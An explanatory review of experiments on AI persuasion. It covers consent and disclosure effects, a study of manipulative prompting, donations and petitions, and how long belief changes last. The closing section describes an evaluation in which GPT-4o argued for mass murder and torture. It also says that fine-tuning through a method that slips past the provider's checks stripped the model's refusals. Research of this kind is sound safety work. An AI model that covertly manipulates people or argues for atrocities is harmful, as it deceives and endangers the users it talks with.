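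Before a persuasive conversation, participants may learn that they are in a study, that the other party is an AI, that it intends to persuade them, or that it may say false things. Debates about consent often fail to distinguish these disclosures, but the rules treat them differently and their effects differ. Researchers can easily vary the last three among people who have agreed to take part, but not the first, because those people already know they are in a study.

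### That the other party is an AI

The Common Rule does not specifically require researchers to tell participants that their partner is an AI, but passing a program off as a person counts as deception under local rules like Northwestern University's.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of deception to test whether AI debunking works only because the debunker is an AI. People might see a machine as impartial, and they may find it less embarrassing to admit doubt to one. The 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the model as an AI or as an "expert", and whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

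Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayesian analysis favoured an explanation without either factor by more than 500,000 to 1, but that ratio covers six possible effects together, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is on the label alone.

The word "expert" only implies a human. In their closing comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who had suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, against 42.7%), but the conclusion also held under the assumption that dropouts hadn't changed their minds.

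A later experiment with a similar design, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found a clear difference. The participants were British and American adults with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 among people who thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human partner believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. They also instructed the model to admit to being an AI if asked.

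Even so, 87 people doubted that their partner was human, and the researchers excluded them. The final sample of 554 was divided into three groups, one of which chatted about the fire department instead of debating. If the groups were equal in size, the doubters were almost a third of those who finished a debate with a supposed human. If they had responded like the people who knew about the AI, including them would have lowered the 13 points to about 11. If none of them had moved at all, the figure would have been just under 9 and most of the gap would have disappeared. The exclusions therefore probably exaggerate the difference but may not account for all of it.

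Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, and that people have grown more suspicious of AI since the earlier experiment. Their participants did rate the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. The elaborate cover stories may also have convinced participants more firmly that their partner was human than the word "expert" did. Both experiments compared an AI label with a human one, but neither included an unlabelled group, so they can't show how disclosing AI differs from saying nothing about the source.

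In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to 2.0. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so many readers learned something new from the label. But the data are from 2024, and if Ballot and colleagues are right about growing suspicion, a repeat might produce a different result.

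Images are an exception. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested labels on social media posts containing AI-generated images, and the labels reduced belief in the claims that the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a picture is evidence largely because someone took it with a camera, so telling people that an AI made it is close to telling them that it may be false.

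### That the AI intends to persuade

If the review board agrees, researchers can leave out of a consent form the fact that participants will be dealing with an AI, which is called incomplete disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* is the best test of what this omission does. Researchers ran the experiment in the United Kingdom from 26 to 31 July 2026, a few days before the EU began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. They wanted to know whether telling people this was enough to protect them.

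Each of the 1,500 participants rated their support for one of 60 policies, chosen because they had been relatively easy to argue for in an earlier experiment. Participants then talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds and rated their support again. The researchers told the model to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups.

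- The 509 people in the control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- Another 494 saw a card with an "AI generated" badge, which explained that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The remaining 497 saw the same card with more text. It warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had orders to conceal its aim. The banner repeated the warning.

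The server that ran the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the model could not adapt to what people had read. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the group that read the AI label and 6.3 in the group that read the statement of intent.

The table shows the effect of each addition, adjusted for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed. Persuasion and warmth are on 100-point scales, and the rest are on seven-point scales.

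| Outcome | Adding the AI label | Adding the statement of intent to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +0.1 | −6.8 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | +1.4 | −5.0 |
| Feeling that it was manipulative | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Arguing back in one's head | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | −0.05 | −0.34 |
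| Support for penalising the campaign | −0.04 | +0.35 |

None of the changes in the label column is statistically significant. For persuasion, the researchers could also rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit they had set in advance. The label gave participants little new information, because 98% of the control group already knew they had talked to an AI.

The statement of intent changed every measure in the table except anger. People who received it wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds than the control group did, so it didn't drive them away. About 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, twice the share in the control group, which suggests that they resisted the arguments and weren't just reluctant to report a change of mind. Their views still moved by 6.3 points, so knowing the aim weakened the persuasion but didn't stop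 it.

The reduction of one half is only a rough figure, because every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot and the experiment didn't measure how far ratings would have drifted without one. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway (a hypothetical figure), the persuasive effect fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%.

The result conflicts with *Just the Facts*, in which announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference to debunking. One possible reason is that the British participants also read that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which could make anyone distrust what follows. The researchers tested the whole card, so they can't say which part caused the effect. Adding a group that learned only the aim would help to settle this.

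An honest consent form would probably reduce the effect by less than half. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds and then saw the banner above and below the chat, yet only 79% remembered the statement of intent afterwards. A sentence on a form that people skim at the start of a survey would have less influence. The control group also knew more than an unsuspecting user would. All three groups read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the control group's awareness of a persuasion attempt averaged about 4.6 out of 7. Everyone gave informed consent and was debriefed at the end.

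### That the AI may say false things

Studies under the exemption for benign behavioral interventions have to warn participants in advance that they may be deceived, though a full review board can sometimes waive the warning. Costello and colleagues included such a warning in the consent form for their conspiracy experiments. A sceptic could argue that it put participants on their guard and made the AI look less dangerous than it is.

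*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments in which an adviser argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. The researchers told the AI that participants had consented to deception, which was broadly true, unlike the Zurich team's assurance. The consent form stated that the study needed some deception and promised a full debriefing.

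Participants still had less information than the model. In the instructions for the conversations, the researchers called the partner "an advisor" and didn't reveal that it was an AI or that it had been told to defend an assigned answer. They warned that the advisor "may not always be correct" and told people to think critically, but a reader could easily take that for an ordinary disclaimer about mistakes. At the end, the researchers explained the deception and gave each person the correct answer to every question.

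Despite these notices, the adviser was very persuasive. In the second experiment, 128 students each had five conversations without learning whether the advice was right. The fifth was about a question the student had been unsure of. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row won that argument 89% of the time, and one that had always been right won 90%. In the third experiment, the AI argued against correct answers that people were very confident about, and the consistently wrong adviser still won 48% of the time. This fell to 21% when participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

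Concrete proof that the adviser had been wrong therefore greatly reduced its influence. The effect of the consent form is unknown, because everyone who took part had read it. Some evidence suggests the form didn't make people especially alert to deceit. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, participants with the consistently wrong adviser rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations.

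The closest test of a warning in a persuasive conversation used a warning about political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and their beliefs changed 23% less than those of participants who read no warning. A stronger warning, which added the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced the change by 28%, and people argued back more.

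Another group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased in some unspecified way and are not a definitive source of truth. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this one. A consent form that mentions "some deception" is closer to the general warning, so the 28% would be a poor estimate of its effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told the model to stay truthful, so their warnings were about a slanted adviser rather than a lying one.

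Warnings about error can reduce the influence of a biased AI in simpler tasks. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified pictures of tissue for an invented disease, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of the three experiments, stressing the AI's error rate or giving a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to pick up its bias. In the third, people who had the warning and the AI's help still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. Participants could check each suggestion by seeing which colour of cell was more common. Someone listening to an AI describe a supposed classified document can't check its claims that way, so the same warning might be less effective in a conversation.

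### That there is a study at all

To measure the effect of knowing about a study, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group about it, not tell another, and expose both groups to the same persuasion. The people who aren't told can't have consented, so including them requires a waiver of consent.

An ethics board might waive consent for a test on a trivial subject, such as a library chatbot that recommends one novel over another. But the result might not carry over to vaccines or elections, where people have more reason to be guarded and a board would be least willing to waive consent.

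Even with a waiver, the usual measurements would reveal the study, because almost anyone asked to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat would suspect an experiment. Researchers would need an outcome they could observe in both groups without asking, such as which book people borrow. They would also have to count everyone they assigned to the informed group, including those who declined to take part. Otherwise they would be comparing volunteers with the general public.

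The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Participants may report more change than they feel because they think the researchers want it, or they may scrutinise everything because they expect a trick. Kalla points out that real chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This is a separate issue, because researchers could make the conversation optional while still telling everyone about the study.

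### What the compromises leave uncontrolled

To withhold information from participants with their permission, researchers most often ask them to agree in advance to unspecified deception. Participants can agree in the consent form, as in the study with the wrong advisers, or through the recruitment panel. Ballot and colleagues used the panel, inviting only users of Prolific, a paid survey site, who had already said they were willing to join deceptive studies. The invitation then doesn't have to mention deception, so it should arouse less suspicion.

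People who agree to be deceived may be more trusting than average, or more confident that they will spot the trick, and an experiment that includes only them can't show which. They may also go looking for the deception. The 87 doubters suggest that this is a real problem, though the spelling mistakes and office hours might also have failed to fool people who had never heard of deceptive studies. Ballot and colleagues drew all their groups from the same pool, so the comparison between labels is still fair within that pool.

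A longer gap between agreement and experiment would let suspicion fade. It would also weaken the consent, since a person who agreed a year ago may have forgotten or now feel differently about the subject. Researchers could test whether the gap matters by inviting some people a week after they agree and others six months after. If the two groups responded alike, the agreement would probably not be distorting the result much.

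Incomplete disclosure can instead hide only the fact that the AI will argue for a position. The British control group was in roughly this situation, and its answers show the method's weakness, which is that participants guess what they haven't been told. Researchers can ask about those guesses at the end, but by then the conversation has influenced them. Some researchers also let people withdraw their data after the debriefing, as Ballot and colleagues did. This respects participants' wishes, but it can bias the result if those who feel most fooled are the most likely to withdraw.

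A simpler experiment could give a first indication without a waiver. Everyone would consent in the ordinary way, and just before the conversation a random half would see a reminder that researchers will analyse what they say. If the reminder changed the result, that would show that awareness of the study matters, but if it didn't, awareness might still matter, because the other half would also know they were in a study.

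### Which disclosures lower measured persuasion

Telling participants the AI's intent and instructions has the clearest effect, and it roughly halved persuasion in the British experiment. An AI label on written arguments and chats doesn't seem to change how persuasive they are compared with no label. It may lower persuasion compared with a convincing human identity, but the two direct tests had conflicting results. Specific warnings of partisan bias lower persuasion by about a quarter. Nobody seems to have used a control group to test the effect of a plain warning that the AI may lie, or of knowing that one is in a study.

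Researchers can therefore often postpone the most important disclosure, the AI's aim, until the debriefing. An experiment that withholds this aim can give a reasonable estimate of hidden persuasion among people who know they are in a study, so consent doesn't automatically hide the danger. The warning about deception in the conspiracy experiments is more concerning. If it works like the partisan warnings, the AI would have been more persuasive without it, and the published effects are too small. Boards that require the warning could help settle this by allowing a version of the study that uses harmless falsehoods and leaves half the participants unwarned.

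## Harms, real actions and lasting effects that experiments leave unmeasured

Consent and disclosure may change the size of a measured effect, but some effects are never measured at all. Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot ruin someone's finances to test whether it could, and they rarely follow participants for more than a few weeks. In a large Google DeepMind study of manipulation, for example, researchers wanted to measure harm but had to settle for small substitutes.

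### How Google DeepMind tested manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). They use "manipulation" to mean influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers facts and reasons the person can examine.

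The persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. Each participant rated their view from 0 to 100 and was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions.

- With explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques to reach it.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
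- In the control condition, participants turned over information cards and did not talk to an AI.

The cards also favoured one side, so the study shows how much a conversation with the AI adds to their effect. Most persuasion experiments instead compare the AI with a chat on a neutral subject, and the same AI would probably have looked more persuasive in that comparison.

Participants rated their view again after at least five exchanges or after the cards. They then faced two commitment tasks, one that cost nothing and one that involved their own bonus.

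In the public policy experiments, the AI argued for or against a proposal such as ending tax breaks for private schools. Participants could then sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group that shared their final view. The researchers had invented the groups and barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the groups up.

In the finance experiments, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one while the AI promoted one of the two. Afterwards they could ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a further £1 on their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One supplement was stronger, and the other had fewer or better-known side effects. Participants could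 ask for a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The funds and supplements were also fictitious, and no investment took place. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check their understanding, which makes a debriefing harder to skip. But the researchers did not ask participants to rate their beliefs again afterwards, so any remaining effect is unknown. Google DeepMind's own review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research.

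### What the AI changed

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers people who began opposed to the position of the AI or the cards and ended in favor of it. "Firmer view" covers people who began neutral or already in favor of that position and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
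|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Firmer view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Firmer view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
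| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Firmer view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Actions changed less than beliefs, and only two of the six commitment tasks, the petition and the staked bonus, showed differences that chance would not easily explain.

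Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results in health. The model's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it repetitive and dull, and participants' ratings support this. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. The result is not very reassuring because, although safeguards would also protect real users, strong cards only make the AI look weak by comparison.

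The researchers' finance measure counts anyone who staked the bonus on their own final strategy, including people who had resisted the AI's advice. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who felt more confident after talking the decision through.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. It is easier to test than persuasive efficacy because the test doesn't require changing anyone's mind. If propensity predicted efficacy, researchers could avoid many of the ethical problems of persuasion experiments.

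Akbulut and colleagues had another AI check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was not (non-explicit steering). Yet the share of people who changed their minds was similar, at 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and chance could account for the difference.

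Some techniques may even have backfired. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources like the news media. These are only correlations, so the appeals to fear may not have made the AI less persuasive. A model might start frightening people because they are already resisting.

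The counting was also imprecise. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set, and it agreed only slightly with experts on a small sample of those harder cases. Such errors would make any real link between a technique and its effect look weaker than it is.

The researchers did not count techniques in finance or health. Explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on one of the two belief measures in finance and on both in health. The published conclusion that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy is therefore fair, but it does not mean that the two are unrelated. A developer who trained a model to manipulate less often could not assume that it had become less persuasive.

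### Serious harm and the EU's legal threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues quote it. The researchers deliberately measured outcomes below that threshold, mainly because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They also wanted to detect smaller harms, which can add up across a population.

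Under the terms they were given, British participants who invested their extra £1 could lose at most 50p. Nobody risked their savings or stopped taking a prescribed medicine. The researchers also report that they could prompt the model more adversarially against simulated participants than was ethically acceptable with people.

The law therefore applies to a level of harm that researchers can't ethically cause. A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, because the ban also covers practices that are "likely" to cause harm. But to judge what is likely, the regulator would have to extrapolate from the loss of 50p in an experiment to the loss of someone's pension.

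Small stakes make the estimated damage too low. They also give the persuader little reason to persist, whereas a fraudster who hopes to gain thousands might spend weeks persuading the same person and forge documents. But small stakes could make the estimated share of people who comply too high, because someone might gamble a pound they have just been given on a chatbot's advice but call their daughter before moving their pension. No experiment here shows which of these effects is larger.

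### Real actions for good causes and bad ones

Researchers can measure real actions when the cause is good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a revised version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first chatted by text with an AI, some with a professional canvasser, and some with an AI about an unrelated subject. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

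The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This is strong evidence that an AI can get people to donate real money, at least in small amounts and for a well-known charity. The canvassers worked in an unfamiliar medium, so the comparison does not show that an AI would beat them on a doorstep.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a conversation with an AI would lead people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment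 and 19.7 in the second.

No comparable figure exists for a harmful cause. Researchers could refund money that an AI had persuaded someone to give to a fraud, but they could not easily take back a signature on a petition to harass a minority, and the people the petition targeted would never have consented. Earlier research has gone no further than mock social media posts for the same reason.

Google DeepMind's study avoided part of the problem by inventing campaign groups, so participants believed they were giving money away but nobody received any. The AI raised the share of donors by only about 3 percentage points over the control group, and the difference was not significant. Comparing this result with the 21 pence for Save the Children can't show that people are careful with causes they don't know, because the two studies differ in too many ways. In Google DeepMind's study, the AI argued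 about a policy and not for a donation, the control group read persuasive cards, and the result is the share of people who gave anything, while the Save the Children figure is an average amount. The invented groups also campaigned for ordinary political positions, so the experiment did not test donations to a bad cause either.

Researchers can't fill the gap by inferring actions from beliefs. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and then eight persuasion strategies. Those that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for gaining signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. With so few combinations to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link between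 attitude change and signing. Still, it isn't safe to assume that when an AI raises belief in a conspiracy theory, harmful behaviour will rise in proportion.

The AI also changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. If the same is true of harmful causes, the people most likely to act would be those who already sympathise. Costello and colleagues excluded these people from their conspiracy experiments by accepting only undecided participants. A review board would also be reluctant to let an AI urge committed believers to act.

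The charity figure probably overstates how easily an AI could raise money from the general public for a harmful cause, since most people approve of helping children and may want to look generous. It could be too low for people who already sympathize with the harmful cause.

### Vulnerable people and minors

The donation and petition experiments recruited only adults. Participants in the donation study were also fluent English speakers who had chosen to join a paid survey site. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship, romance and the exploitation of vulnerable groups as subjects for future work. These experiments therefore cannot show how an AI would affect a lonely 14-year-old or someone in a manic episode.

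Researchers have strong ethical reasons to exclude children and seriously ill people from persuasion experiments. Such people may not understand a warning that the AI could mislead them, so consent protects them less. They may also find a debriefing harder to follow, and the same change in belief could harm them more. Becoming slightly more doubtful about medication might have no consequences for a healthy participant, but it could lead someone with psychosis to stop taking their tablets.

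Leaving out vulnerable people, such as children and isolated adults, probably makes estimates of persuasion too low, although the evidence is indirect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimated that the effect of debunking ranged from about 7 to 21 points across different kinds of participant. Those with more trust in generative AI changed their minds more. If a child or an isolated adult trusts a chatbot more than the average survey participant does, it may persuade them more easily. But that study measured persuasion towards the truth, and some vulnerable people are deeply suspicious, which could make them harder to persuade.

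Differences between countries are another reason not to extrapolate. In Google DeepMind's study, participants in India differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the direction of the difference depended on the outcome measured. On health and public policy, fewer Indian participants became firmer in their views, but more made commitments. If healthy adults in three countries respond this differently, an average from any of them is a poor guide to how children would respond.

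### Relationships that last for months

Most participants in these studies talk to the AI only once and have no prior relationship with it. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who uses a companion chatbot may talk to it every evening for a year and tell it things they have told nobody else.

To test whether a companion chatbot could exploit a person's trust, researchers would have to let that trust develop, have the chatbot use it against the person, and then reveal that the chatbot had been working for the researchers. Debriefing, which can correct a false claim about a vaccine, can't restore a friendship that the participant thought was real. Consent would also be weak, because people can't know when they sign a form how attached they will be months later.

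Short experiments may underestimate how persuasive a trusted AI companion can be. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They mean this as a limit on their claim that AI is more persuasive than humans, but an AI that someone has come to trust might gain the same advantage.

In Kalla's eight-week test, by contrast, covert persuasion about economic policy hardly changed people's views, which suggests that time alone does not make an AI persuasive. But eight weeks with a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a year with an AI companion, and most people do not confide about economic policy.

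Some research on this question would be ethical. A companion chatbot could recommend a film or a kind of exercise after one day, one month and six months to participants who have agreed that it will sometimes make suggestions for research. If its recommendations became more effective over time, that would be evidence that relationships strengthen persuasion. Such a study would be expensive and many people would drop out, which probably explains part of the gap in research.

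### Why immediate correction hides how long a false belief lasts

If researchers correct a false belief on the day of the experiment, they can later measure only the combined effect of the persuasion and the correction. To see how long the persuasion would have lasted on its own, they would have to leave some participants uncorrected. Those people might act on the falsehood or repeat it to others during each extra week of measurement. A more careful debriefing at the end could not remove this risk, because the measurement requires leaving the belief uncorrected until then.

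The rules allow some delays, and researchers have used them for trivial falsehoods. In Greenspan and Loftus's video experiment, about three-quarters of the uncorrected students who had accepted a false detail still gave it about eight days later. So a falsehood can last a week when nothing contradicts it. Doctors and the news would contradict a false claim about a vaccine, but people might also find support for it online.

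How long persuasion lasts matters less when someone acts on it at once. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on what they gave. The charity had still received the original donations. Likewise, if an AI persuades someone to transfer their savings, becoming sceptical again a few days later hardly helps them.

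### How long permitted persuasion lasts

Researchers can follow people for months if the AI argued for the truth or for an ordinary political position, since neither seems to need correcting. Three such follow-ups had very different results.

The most durable result comes from debunking. In the first experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, a conversation with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than a neutral chat did. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant change in belief from the end of the conversation to either 10 days or two months later. When they pessimistically assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points. These figures are provisional because the paper carries an expression of concern.

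Changes in political attitudes faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after GPT-4o had argued with British participants about a political issue.

The longest follow-up is in the 2026 paper on expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people again about policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers estimated that 14% of it remained. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some persuasion probably lasted, but it may have been very little. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance.

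In Costello and colleagues' first study of an AI that argued for conspiracy theories, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points. The table is based on the untested assumption that, without a correction, this increase would have faded at the same rate as the effects of permitted persuasion.

| Source of the rate | What the AI had argued about | Time since the conversation | Share retained | What would remain of 13.6 points |
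|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories, against | Two months | About 100% | 13.6 |
| The same, if dropouts reverted | Conspiracy theories, against | Two months | 76% | 10.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political issues | One month | 36–42% | 4.9–5.7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political issues | Five to ten months | 14% | 1.9 |

An undecided person who went from 50 to 63.6 might therefore still be at 63.6 two months later, or back at about 52 by the following year. The subject or the kind of argument must matter as well as the delay, because the debunking effect was larger after two months than the political effect was after one month.

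There is reason to think a false conspiracy belief would last as long as the effect of debunking, since both concern a factual claim and in both cases the AI supplies detailed evidence tailored to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with immediate persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. People who can't spot a falsehood during the conversation may have no reason to stop believing it afterwards.

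The main reason to expect a false belief to fade faster is that the truth has more support outside the conversation. Someone who has been talked out of a conspiracy theory can look it up and find that reliable sources support what the AI said. The same sources will contradict an AI that talked someone into the theory, but that person has to look them up and still trust them.

The political rates seem to be the more cautious guide for a false belief that others regularly contradict, and the debunking rate seems more cautious for one that people never check or discuss. Even the debunking rate could be too low for someone whose friends share the belief, because the friends may strengthen it.

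These averages also don't show who keeps the belief. If 14% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of the change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the rest kept none. The second case is more worrying, because the people still convinced might act on the belief or recruit others. Researchers who hold the individual ratings could check which case occurred for permitted persuasion without running another experiment.

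### Who takes part, and what they know

The published effects are also uncertain estimates of ordinary persuasion, because participants and their circumstances are unusual. Payment is probably the most important difference, because participants agree in return to read what the AI writes and stay for a minimum number of exchanges, whereas an ordinary user can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The estimates are therefore too high for people who merely come across a persuasive chatbot.

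How closely participants pay attention during the study seems to matter less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their debunking experiment with people from a survey supplier known for inattentive respondents. Belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 16.8 and 12.3 in the two main experiments. Because this sample was smaller, its result is uncertain enough that attention may have made no difference. But these respondents had also agreed to the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when people can ignore the AI.

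Estimates based on undecided participants are probably also too high for people with firm views, who have more reasons to resist. In the debunking experiments, the effect was smallest among those who said the conspiracy theory was very important to their view of the world, and it was about 6 points in the most committed group. There is still no good reason to assume that the effect on people with firm views would be zero. In the political experiments, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

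Studies that disclose the AI's aim will underestimate hidden persuasion. In the British experiment on transparency, stating the AI's aim roughly halved its influence. This bias doesn't affect every study equally. Google DeepMind hid the AI's goal until the debriefing, and participants in the donation experiment did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

These errors affect different quantities, so they don't cancel out. Payment and undecided views mainly inflate estimates of the average effect of one conversation on the general public. The low stakes, the absence of vulnerable people and the short acquaintance with the chatbot mainly hide what could happen to a few people who trust a chatbot and have a lot to lose. The published figures could therefore overstate how far AI will shift public opinion while understating the worst harm it could do to one person.

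## Whether indirect tests can fill the gaps

No review board would let researchers measure how many people an AI can talk into joining a terrorist group. Researchers can study that danger indirectly by checking whether a model is willing to argue for terrorism, having it argue with another model that plays a person, or testing how well it persuades real people on a milder topic. They can also ask raters to judge arguments meant for somebody else, or study what happens when the public uses AI. AI companies already rely on some of this evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

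### Testing whether a model will try

The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade in the direction it was told to, whether or not it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure this rate, with AI models playing every role.

1. The researchers give the model under test a statement and tell it to persuade the user that the statement is right.
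2. GPT-4o plays the user. It starts with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100, so it always opposes the statement at first.
3. The two models talk, usually for three rounds.
4. A judge, also GPT-4o, reads the conversation and decides whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. A separate model picks out refusals.

The 600 statements include harmless facts and opinions, conspiracy theories, and arguments for undermining human control of AI. One category of 100 statements covers plainly harmful acts such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking.

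Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful ones in 59 cases out of 100. When the researchers rewrote these harmful statements as direct requests for help with the act itself, GPT-4o refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered requests to help with a crime much better than requests to argue for one. This finding is useful because a company can fix such a fault without knowing whether the arguments would have convinced anybody.

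A determined user could also remove most of the protection GPT-4o had. Kowal and colleagues retrained it through OpenAI's customisation service, using a method that gets past the service's checks. Across five kinds of harmful act, its attempt rates rose from 48–91% to 93–100%.

The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with the majority verdict of three researchers on a sample of messages 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on harmful topics. Other judge models put GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics between 56% and 65%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead of GPT-4o, the persuader's refusal rate fell from 28% to 19%. A model's willingness to persuade therefore depends partly on how the user talks, and a real person who is lonely or already sympathetic might get a different response than a simulated opponent would.

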